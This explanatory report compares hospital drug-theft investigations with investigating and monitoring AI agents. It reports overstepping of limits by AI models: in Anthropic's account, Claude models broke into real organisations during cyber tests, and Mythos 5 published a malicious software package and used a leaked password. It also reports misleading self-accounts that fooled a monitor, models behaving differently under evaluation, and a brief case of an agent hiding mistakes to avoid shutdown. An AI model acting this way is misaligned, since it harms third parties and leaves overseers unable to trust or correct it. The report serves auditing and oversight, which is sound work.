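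An investigator then compares the suspect's withdrawals with her patients' charts. At the hospitals Knight and colleagues studied, this audit took 4 to 20 hours by hand and 10 to 30 minutes with merged data. The time saved matters most for innocent staff. If software flags 60 nurses, of whom 50 are honest, checking them all by hand would take 240 to 1,200 hours, so most of the honest nurses would wait a long time to be cleared. With merged data, it would take 10 to 30 hours.

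ASHP wants people from outside the suspect's unit to take part in the investigation, because the suspect's own managers may be biased. In Wolters Kluwer's *Better awareness and data-driven tools are first steps in combating drug diversion* (2023), Kenneth Mishark, a doctor who works on diversion prevention at Mayo, says that thieves are often the most admired nurses on the ward, because they come in early and offer to give drugs for other nurses to stay near the supply. Mishark also recommends cameras above the cabinets, mainly because the footage clears most suspects, for example by showing that someone miscounted.

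If the audit finds more evidence, the hospital interviews the suspect. Wolters Kluwer (2025) advises interviewers to begin and end by saying that they want to help. Investigators should check any confession against the records, because a frightened person may admit to something she didn't do, and a thief may admit only to what the hospital can already prove.

Hospitals may test a suspect for drugs, but they often overlook testing for infections that could have spread to patients. *Tennessee's Drug Diversion Investigation Team* (Wren, Evans and colleagues, 2023) covers 49 licensed health workers whom the state investigated for stealing injectable drugs between 2020 and 2022. The team advised seven facilities to notify and test patients. In two cases, later tests on the worker showed that no further action was necessary. Only 5 of the 34 facilities the team asked had a policy for testing suspects'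 blood for infections. Without such a policy, a hospital may have to alarm patients who were never at risk.

American hospitals must report any theft or significant loss to the DEA within one business day. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, also lists others to notify: the police, state licensing boards and, if someone has tampered with a drug, the Food and Drug Administration's criminal investigators. ASHP advises notifying the DEA even when the hospital can't tell how much is missing. It also recommends a policy of full disclosure to affected patients and their families.

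### Colleagues' reports

Mishark says most of Mayo's cases come from "people reporting other people". The Erlanger nurse anaesthetist's colleagues also noticed a problem before the software did. Colleagues can see slurred speech or a swapped syringe, neither of which a cabinet's log records. But someone who reports a nurse may have to work beside her the next day, so ASHP wants hospitals to accept anonymous reports, keep the reporter's identity confidential and protect staff from retaliation. Mayo set up a 24-hour hotline and advertised it on its dispensing cabinets with the slogan "Save Your Co-worker's Life".

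Strict punishments can discourage these reports. Keith Berge, the Mayo anaesthesiologist whom Clark interviewed, recommends zero tolerance for anyone who fails to witness waste properly. That may make witnesses more careful, but a nurse who signed without looking and later suspects her colleague would risk her own job by saying so. Hospitals that want to hear from her probably need to be lenient with people who come forward.

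### The cost of silence

The travelling radiology technician who gave hepatitis C to nearly 50 patients had previously been removed from two hospitals on suspicion of taking fentanyl, one in Pittsburgh in 2008 and one in Arizona in 2010. Each time he found work in another state.

*Large Outbreak of Hepatitis C Virus Associated With Drug Diversion by a Healthcare Technician* (Alroy-Preis et al., 2018) describes how New Hampshire's health department traced the outbreak to the technician in 2012. The investigation began with four new infections linked to one hospital's heart catheterisation laboratory, in three patients and the technician. The department tested 1,074 of the laboratory's patients and found the same strain in 32. Door-card records showed that the technician was in the building on the days when patients caught the virus. Investigators in other states then found more cases at hospitals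 where he had worked earlier.

The first hospital might have prevented all of these infections by making sure that later employers knew why he left. Wren and colleagues recommend that hospitals tell each other when a former employee is "not eligible for rehire". Berge recommends involving the police, partly because a public record warns future employers.

Hospitals may keep quiet because reporting a theft can be expensive. Massachusetts General Hospital told the DEA about the two nurses who stole nearly 16,000 pills, and still paid $2.3 million in 2015. The payment was for the hospital's own failures of security and record-keeping, which prosecutors alleged had allowed staff to steal drugs. The risk of such a payment gives hospitals a good reason to improve their controls, but it may also discourage them from reporting a theft, since one report may lead to an audit of everything else.

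### The same steps for an agent

Suppose a monitor flags an $86,000 payment that AP-3, the hospital's invoice agent, made to a strange account. The investigation could follow much the same order:

| Step | Nurse | AP-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop access | Suspend her cabinet login | Revoke its credentials and those of any helper agents |
| Save the evidence | Keep footage, logs and syringes | Freeze the logs; copy its instructions, memory and files; note the model version |
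| Measure the damage | Compare withdrawals with charts | Trace every system it reached, using bank and network records |
| Find the cause | Interview her | Question it, then rerun the session |
| Find others at risk | Test patients for infection | Check every other copy of the model |

The hospital can suspend AP-3 on weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a nurse, because a mistaken suspension would mostly delay payments rather than harm an innocent person. This holds only if someone can still pay the oxygen supplier by hand. The hospital should replace every password that AP-3 could have read, because a copied password still works after the agent loses its own access. It should also cut AP-3's connections before shutting down its machine, since a shutdown may erase temporary files that investigators need.

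The last step is more urgent for agents than for staff, because AP-3's copies may well do the same thing, including at other organisations, while one nurse's theft is little evidence that her colleagues are stealing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses its model Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real computers during a test for Anthropic and took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. The hospital should restrict what AP-3's copies can do until it knows the cause. If the cause was a fraudulent email, the hospital should also find out which copies opened it.

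### How Anthropic investigated its own models

Anthropic's inquiry into the first of those tests is one of the most detailed published investigations of agents' misbehaviour. It began after, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

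In the tests, the models had to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

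The July report called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. Its reason was that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its investigators had by then tested Mythos 5's account in several ways:

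| What the investigators did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Read the reasoning that the model wrote during the attack | It clearly treated what it saw as signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions |
| Showed the same results, one at a time, to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems |
| Paused the session at many points and asked about real-world harm | Admissions peaked at about 88% soon after the model chose its plan, then fell to near zero |
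| Told the model that operators wouldn't read its answer | Admissions rose from 13% to 27% |
| Added evidence that the target was real and reran part of the session | At one point, statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often |

The second test is the most useful for an auditor because it works like a blind count. The copies saw the evidence without the history of the attack, and they could recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was therefore capable of reading the evidence correctly, and Anthropic concluded that the model had instead interpreted it in a way that justified continuing. Anthropic also judged the model reckless, because only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

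This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Tools for examining the model's internal activity found a "this is real" signal in 19% of the actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated. Those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

Rerunning the sessions also cast doubt on another model's good behaviour. In July, Anthropic was encouraged that an unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When investigators reran the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It may have stopped the first time by luck, which nobody could have known from the original log.

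The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to its behaviour, whereas a notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. If AP-3's mistake was about permission, a hospital would not correct it by making the task look more realistic.

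The first search for incidents was incomplete too. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access, and one transcript in that group contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. Many of the reruns also started partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing what was already in the log. Still, the assessment is more credible because Anthropic published evidence against its earlier, more flattering explanation. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

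### Why an agent's account isn't proof

Like the reasoning in its log, AP-3's explanation can give investigators a lead, such as an email to search for, but it can't clear the agent.

Anthropic found that a model's explanation could also mislead the software monitoring it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When investigators removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. AP-3's investigators could likewise read the log first without the agent's comments.

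An agent's confession is not much better evidence than its denial. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to attack the real company. When investigators asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. That was correct, but the question was leading. A nurse who confesses can lead the hospital to a hidden vial or describe a theft nobody knew about, whereas AP-3 may simply agree with the questioner. Investigators should therefore vary the wording of their questions and look for evidence outside the conversation.

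### Motive and deterrence

Many hospital controls depend on motives that agents don't have. Addiction makes staff steal repeatedly, which gives the hospital more chances to catch them, and it can make them visibly ill. Staff can also go to prison or lose the licence they need to earn a living. Mayo dismisses people it catches but offers them treatment, which gives an addicted nurse a reason to confess that AP-3 doesn't have.

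Fear of discovery may also prevent thefts. Berge says diversion almost stopped where Mayo collected leftover drugs and tested some at random. He thinks the testing deterred staff because they expected to get caught. This is one doctor's account, not a controlled study, and some thieves may have switched to methods the tests couldn't detect. But the testing plausibly prevented more thefts than it detected. Random checks on AP-3's payments, however, might catch errors without making the agent more careful.

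One could reply that developers can use training as a punishment, and training does change behaviour. In a simulated version of the break-in exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where giving up earned a reward. That version's reasoning was less biased than the released model's. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

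But this is closer to teaching a nurse good habits than to threatening her with prison. It changes what the model tends to do, whether or not the model expects to be caught. It is also incomplete, since the newer models still misbehaved in almost a third of runs, although the simulation was designed to provoke them.

A threat of shutdown is less promising. Anthropic didn't test threats, but it tested reminders to stay within the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A threat at the top of AP-3's instructions might lose its effect in the same way. It would also do little if the agent decided that the situation wasn't real. An agent that did act to avoid shutdown would have a reason to hide its mistakes from the auditor.

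Giving agents an acceptable way to stop may work better. When investigators told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to give up eight times, but a configuration error prevented it from ending the task. It went on to break into a stranger's computer. The hospital should let AP-3 hand a confusing invoice to a clerk, and make sure the handover works.

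Fear of punishment still affects the people who run the agents. A manager who might be fired for leaving an agent unmonitored has a reason to monitor it, or to hide what it did.

### Who has to hear about it

A hospital has to tell the DEA about even a single stolen vial of a drug, whether or not the theft hurt anyone. Under the main laws on AI incidents, the duty to report depends much more on how serious the harm is.

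California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's incidents probably fell outside it, because they apparently injured nobody and the company found no attempt at concealment. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits these break-ins better.

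Both laws put these duties on the developer, so a hospital that uses AP-3 would have few AI-specific duties. If the agent leaked patients' records, American privacy law would require the hospital to tell those patients within 60 days, as it would after any other leak. But if the agent paid $86,000 to a fraudster, the hospital might have no duty to tell AP-3's developer or other hospitals that use the same model.

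Other users of a faulty model would need to know about the problem, because the model can work at thousands of organisations at once, while the technician with hepatitis C could work at only one or two. No licensing board keeps a record of a model's misconduct, and the victims may not report it either. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two it had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look.

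## Testing whether the controls catch misuse

An auditor also has to find out how much misuse the controls miss. Hospitals can't learn this from their own records of drug theft, because those records leave out the thefts nobody noticed.

### Why hospitals don't know their detection rate

The number of thieves a hospital catches can be misleading. If a hospital improves its controls and catches ten nurses in a year instead of five, theft will appear to have doubled. Canadian hospitals' reports of lost drugs are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Fan and colleagues, the reports doubled each year from 2015, but hospitals may have lost more drugs or just become better at noticing losses.

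Nor do the reports reveal how many thefts there were, since the 79% that were "unexplained losses" could include spills and miscounts.

Research hasn't filled the gap, since most of the sources Fan and colleagues reviewed weren't formal studies. Four of the sources involved watching staff or auditing a ward in person, and another four tested drug samples. The reviewers suspect that evidence is scarce partly because hospitals without good safeguards can't tell when a theft has happened and so have little to publish. Even the ten-hospital study of detection software tested it only on known thieves.

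### Controls that hospitals have but don't check

A hospital that doesn't know its detection rate can still check whether it has the controls that experts recommend. Bastow and colleagues sent their survey to the 482 people on the diversion association's mailing list in May 2024. They received 101 replies and excluded 35, mostly for being incomplete. The remaining 66 came from 31 states, a response rate of 14%.

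| Practice | Health systems | Single hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Different people order and receive drugs | 87% | 89% |
| Someone audits whether those jobs stay separate | 53% | 64% |
| Cameras cover critical areas where staff handle controlled substances | 100% | 58% |
| Someone monitors the cameras | 47% | 57% of those with cameras |
| A witness watches staff stock the dispensing cabinets | 17% | 36% |
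| Annual training covers signs of tampering | 43% | 36% |

Hospitals seem much better at setting up controls than at checking them. Every health system had cameras, but fewer than half monitored them. Only about a third of the single hospitals had monitored cameras. Unwatched footage can help an investigator after a loss, but it won't alert anyone to a theft. The low figures for stocking are also worrying, because without a witness only the technician sees how many vials go into the drawer.

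Actual practice is probably worse than the replies suggest. The respondents came from a diversion association and were describing their own workplaces, and a health system counted as following a recommendation even if only some of its hospitals did. The replies were also anonymous, so two people from the same hospital could have answered.

Even an accurate survey of this kind would measure what hospitals do, not how many thefts they catch. A hospital could follow every recommendation and still miss a nurse who keeps part of each dose.

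### Six mock thefts

A more direct way to test a control is to stage a theft. *The Limpet controlled drug cabinet alarm and camera* (Mariyaselvam, Pearson and colleagues, 2014) describes such a test in the critical care unit of a hospital in King's Lynn, England. The researchers put a Limpet, a device with a proximity sensor and a camera, inside the unit's drug cupboard, where it photographed anyone who opened the door and recorded the date and time. A member of staff then carried out six mock thefts at random times over four weeks, and the Limpet photographed the staff member every time.

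Six successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a camera that worked only 61% of the time would have a 5% chance of managing six in a row. A bigger limitation is that Mariyaselvam and colleagues tested whether the hospital could identify a thief after discovering a loss, but not whether it would discover the loss. The Limpet photographs everyone who opens the cupboard, whether they are stealing or doing ordinary work, so someone would have to notice that a drug was missing before they had any reason to look through the pictures. The paper doesn't report whether staff noticed any of the six thefts.

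Tests like this are rare, and hospitals have good reasons to be cautious about them. A missing vial might throw suspicion on an innocent nurse. A tester who charted a false dose would be falsifying a real patient's medical record, and no tester could ethically replace a patient's painkiller with saline. The thefts a hospital can safely stage are therefore mostly simple, such as taking a vial from a cupboard, which a stock count should reveal anyway.

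### Planting misuse among an agent's sessions

Testers can stage misuse by an agent with much less risk than misuse by staff. The hospital can connect a copy of AP-3, its invoice agent, to a fake bank and give it invented suppliers, so no real money moves and no colleague comes under suspicion. Once someone has written a test case, software can run it overnight with different suppliers, amounts and documents.

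The tester first chooses which failures to stage. The hospital's risk scores are a good guide because they already list failures such as changed bank details and payments for goods that never arrived. For each failure, the tester either instructs the copy to misbehave or writes its tool calls in advance. The copy's logs then go to the same monitor and reviewers as the real agent's, because giving them to a specially prepared team wouldn't show how well the hospital's ordinary controls work.

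Reviewers can know that the hospital runs tests, but they shouldn't know when it runs them or which sessions the tester planted. They also shouldn't see too many planted cases. If a hospital's two filters normally pass on about three alerts a day, two planted cases a day would make misuse far more common than usual, and reviewers might start looking harder. One case every other day would be less conspicuous, but planting 60 would take four months. A hospital that wants quicker results could test the software with hundreds of cases and use the slow test only for the reviewers.

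Before the test, the tester should give a dated list of the planted cases to someone outside the finance department. That person can step in before a reviewer calls the police about an invented supplier. The list also prevents a dishonest employee from claiming that a real theft was part of the test.

The hospital should measure three things:

- the share of planted cases that reviewers correctly identify as misuse
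- the share of legitimate sessions that the controls flag
- the time from the misuse to the alert, to a person's review and to stopping the agent

An alert that nobody acts on shouldn't count as a success. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an incident in which the company's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. If a test recorded only the time of the alert, this response would look fast.

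The tester should also include some misuse that bypasses one control, such as a payment missing from the agent log. The bank reconciliation should catch it even though the log monitor can't.

### What 60 cases can tell an auditor

If the hospital plants 60 cases and catches 54, its detection rate in the test is 54 ÷ 60 = 90%. Another 60 cases of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different rate, so the hospital should also report a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so the controls might be missing as few as one case in 20 or as many as one in five.

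Four times as many cases would make the interval roughly half as wide. If the hospital caught 216 of 240 cases, also 90%, the interval would be about 86% to 93%.

Catching all 60 wouldn't prove that the controls miss nothing. Controls that miss 5% of cases still have a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching 60 in a row, so a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate near 5%. There is a shortcut for this calculation:

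highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases, if the controls missed none

To show that the miss rate is below about 1%, the hospital would have to catch 300 out of 300.

Estimating the false-alarm rate requires a larger sample, because legitimate sessions are much more common than misuse. If the monitor flagged none of 60 legitimate sessions, its false-alarm rate could be near 5%, which would mean 500 false alarms a day in a hospital with 10,000 daily sessions. If it flagged none of 3,000, the rate would probably be below 0.1%, or fewer than ten false alarms a day. The hospital has plenty of ordinary sessions, but a person has to check them first in case some contain real misuse.

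The hospital should also break down the results by type of misuse. In this invented example, the total is again 54 out of 60:

| Planted misuse | Planted | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a supplier's bank details | 20 | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Paid for goods that never arrived | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Bought something nobody asked for | 10 | 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
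| Sent patient data outside the hospital | 10 | 5 | 50% | 24–76% |
| All cases | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80–95% |

The hospital caught almost all the misuse of money but only half of the data leaks. It would need to plant more leaks to measure how often it misses them. In the meantime, it could restrict which charts its agents can open. *Monitorability* is one name for how easily a monitor can detect what an agent does. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) argues that measurements like these could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

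The 90% also depends on the tester's choice of cases. With equal numbers of each type, the same controls would catch about 86%. An auditor who reads only the total can't tell whether the tester planted mostly easy cases.

The intervals assume the cases are independent. Sixty reruns of one fraudulent email would mostly show how the controls handle that email. Changing the supplier's name each time wouldn't help much, because a monitor that detects the trick once will probably detect it every time.

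### What planted tests can miss

A planted test measures how well the controls catch misuse that the testers thought of. If nobody at the hospital had imagined a nurse swapping fentanyl for tap water, nobody would have tested for it. The developers of ROME, the Alibaba model that mined cryptocurrency, might not have thought to plant a test for mining before it happened.

The hospital can widen its range of test cases by asking people who didn't build the controls to write some, and by copying real incidents from other organisations. It should withhold some cases from the staff who adjust the monitor. Otherwise they may tune it to recognise the test cases, which would raise its score without making it better at catching new kinds of misuse.

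Tests based on past incidents may be too easy, though. Rein thinks current AI models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. A monitor that catches 90% of cases modelled on those incidents might do much worse against a later model that leaves less evidence, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

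Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found behaviour consistent with scheming in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A scheming model appears to share its developers' aims while covertly pursuing its own. According to AINews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research tackle AI scheming with new evaluations*, a new training method reduced covert actions up to 30-fold, but the researchers warned that a model's awareness of its situation could confound the results, so some of the improvement might have come from models recognising that they were in a test.

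Later work supports the concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint research with OpenAI showing how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. In Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5 became about twice as likely to admit that its target might be real when investigators told it that operators wouldn't read the answer. An auditor can't tell from these findings how much better AP-3 would behave in a test, and the effect probably varies between models.

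Whether AP-3 recognizes the test matters most when the tester wants to know how often it would misbehave on its own. If AP-3 handles 500 tempting invoices correctly, it may be trustworthy, or it may have noticed that the suppliers don't exist. Recognition matters less when the tester makes the copy misbehave, because the test then measures the controls rather than the agent's tendencies.

But an AI reviewer could recognise the test too. If it notices that the bank is fake, it might flag the session for that reason or dismiss the payment as harmless, much as Anthropic's monitor dismissed most of Mythos 5's real attack.

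The hospital can check for this problem by adding sham sessions, in which the copy of AP-3 does honest work with the same fake bank and invented suppliers. If the monitor flags sham sessions more often than real ones, it is reacting to the set-up. The tester can also show another AI model 100 pairs of sessions, each with one sham and one real, and ask which is which. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the model gets 80 right, the planted cases probably stand out too, and the tester should make them more realistic before trusting the detection rate.

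### Letting outsiders test the controls

Hospital staff may be reluctant to write a test that could embarrass them, which is a reason to involve outsiders. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, by Rein and Kaufman (2026) for METR, found gaps in the company's monitoring, and OpenAI then expanded what it monitored.

The Drug Enforcement Administration can inspect American hospitals' drug records whether or not the hospitals want it to. An audit like the one at Massachusetts General Hospital can reveal missing stock and missing controls, but it doesn't measure the share of thefts that a hospital notices. To measure that share, inspectors would have to stage thefts and count how many the hospital noticed.

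The evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026 can study how models and monitors behave, but they are there by agreement with the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The published terms differ considerably:

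| Evaluator | Access | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Sensitive information in categories set beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

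Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but decides which material falls into the protected categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the original agreement allows. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The full findings also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's managers can't keep them entirely to themselves.

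Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI has broken the promise of "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

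Hospital experience suggests that limits on conversations are a serious weakness. Mayo learned of most of its drug thefts from colleagues, and an inspector who could speak only to approved nurses would probably hear less. By early December, Apollo Research was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

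The public may be unable to check a study's findings even when the investigators had deep access. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For that study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

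A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and refused to provide the unredacted report because the information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Hospitals have much less to lose from disclosing counts of missing fentanyl, which contain no trade secrets.

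METR can still disagree with Anthropic in public, which makes it more useful than an evaluator that only repeats the company's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

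Evaluators who have access still have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it.

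Planted tests can produce a claim specific enough to check, though they can't settle the larger question that Cotra raises. If a company says, "Our monitor caught 54 of 60 planted cases, and we stopped the agent within ten minutes in 50 of them," someone else could repeat the test and might find that the claim is false. Outsiders should write some of the cases and keep them secret until the test is over. The company could then publish the number of cases of each type, the detections, the false alarms and the delays without revealing how it trains its models.
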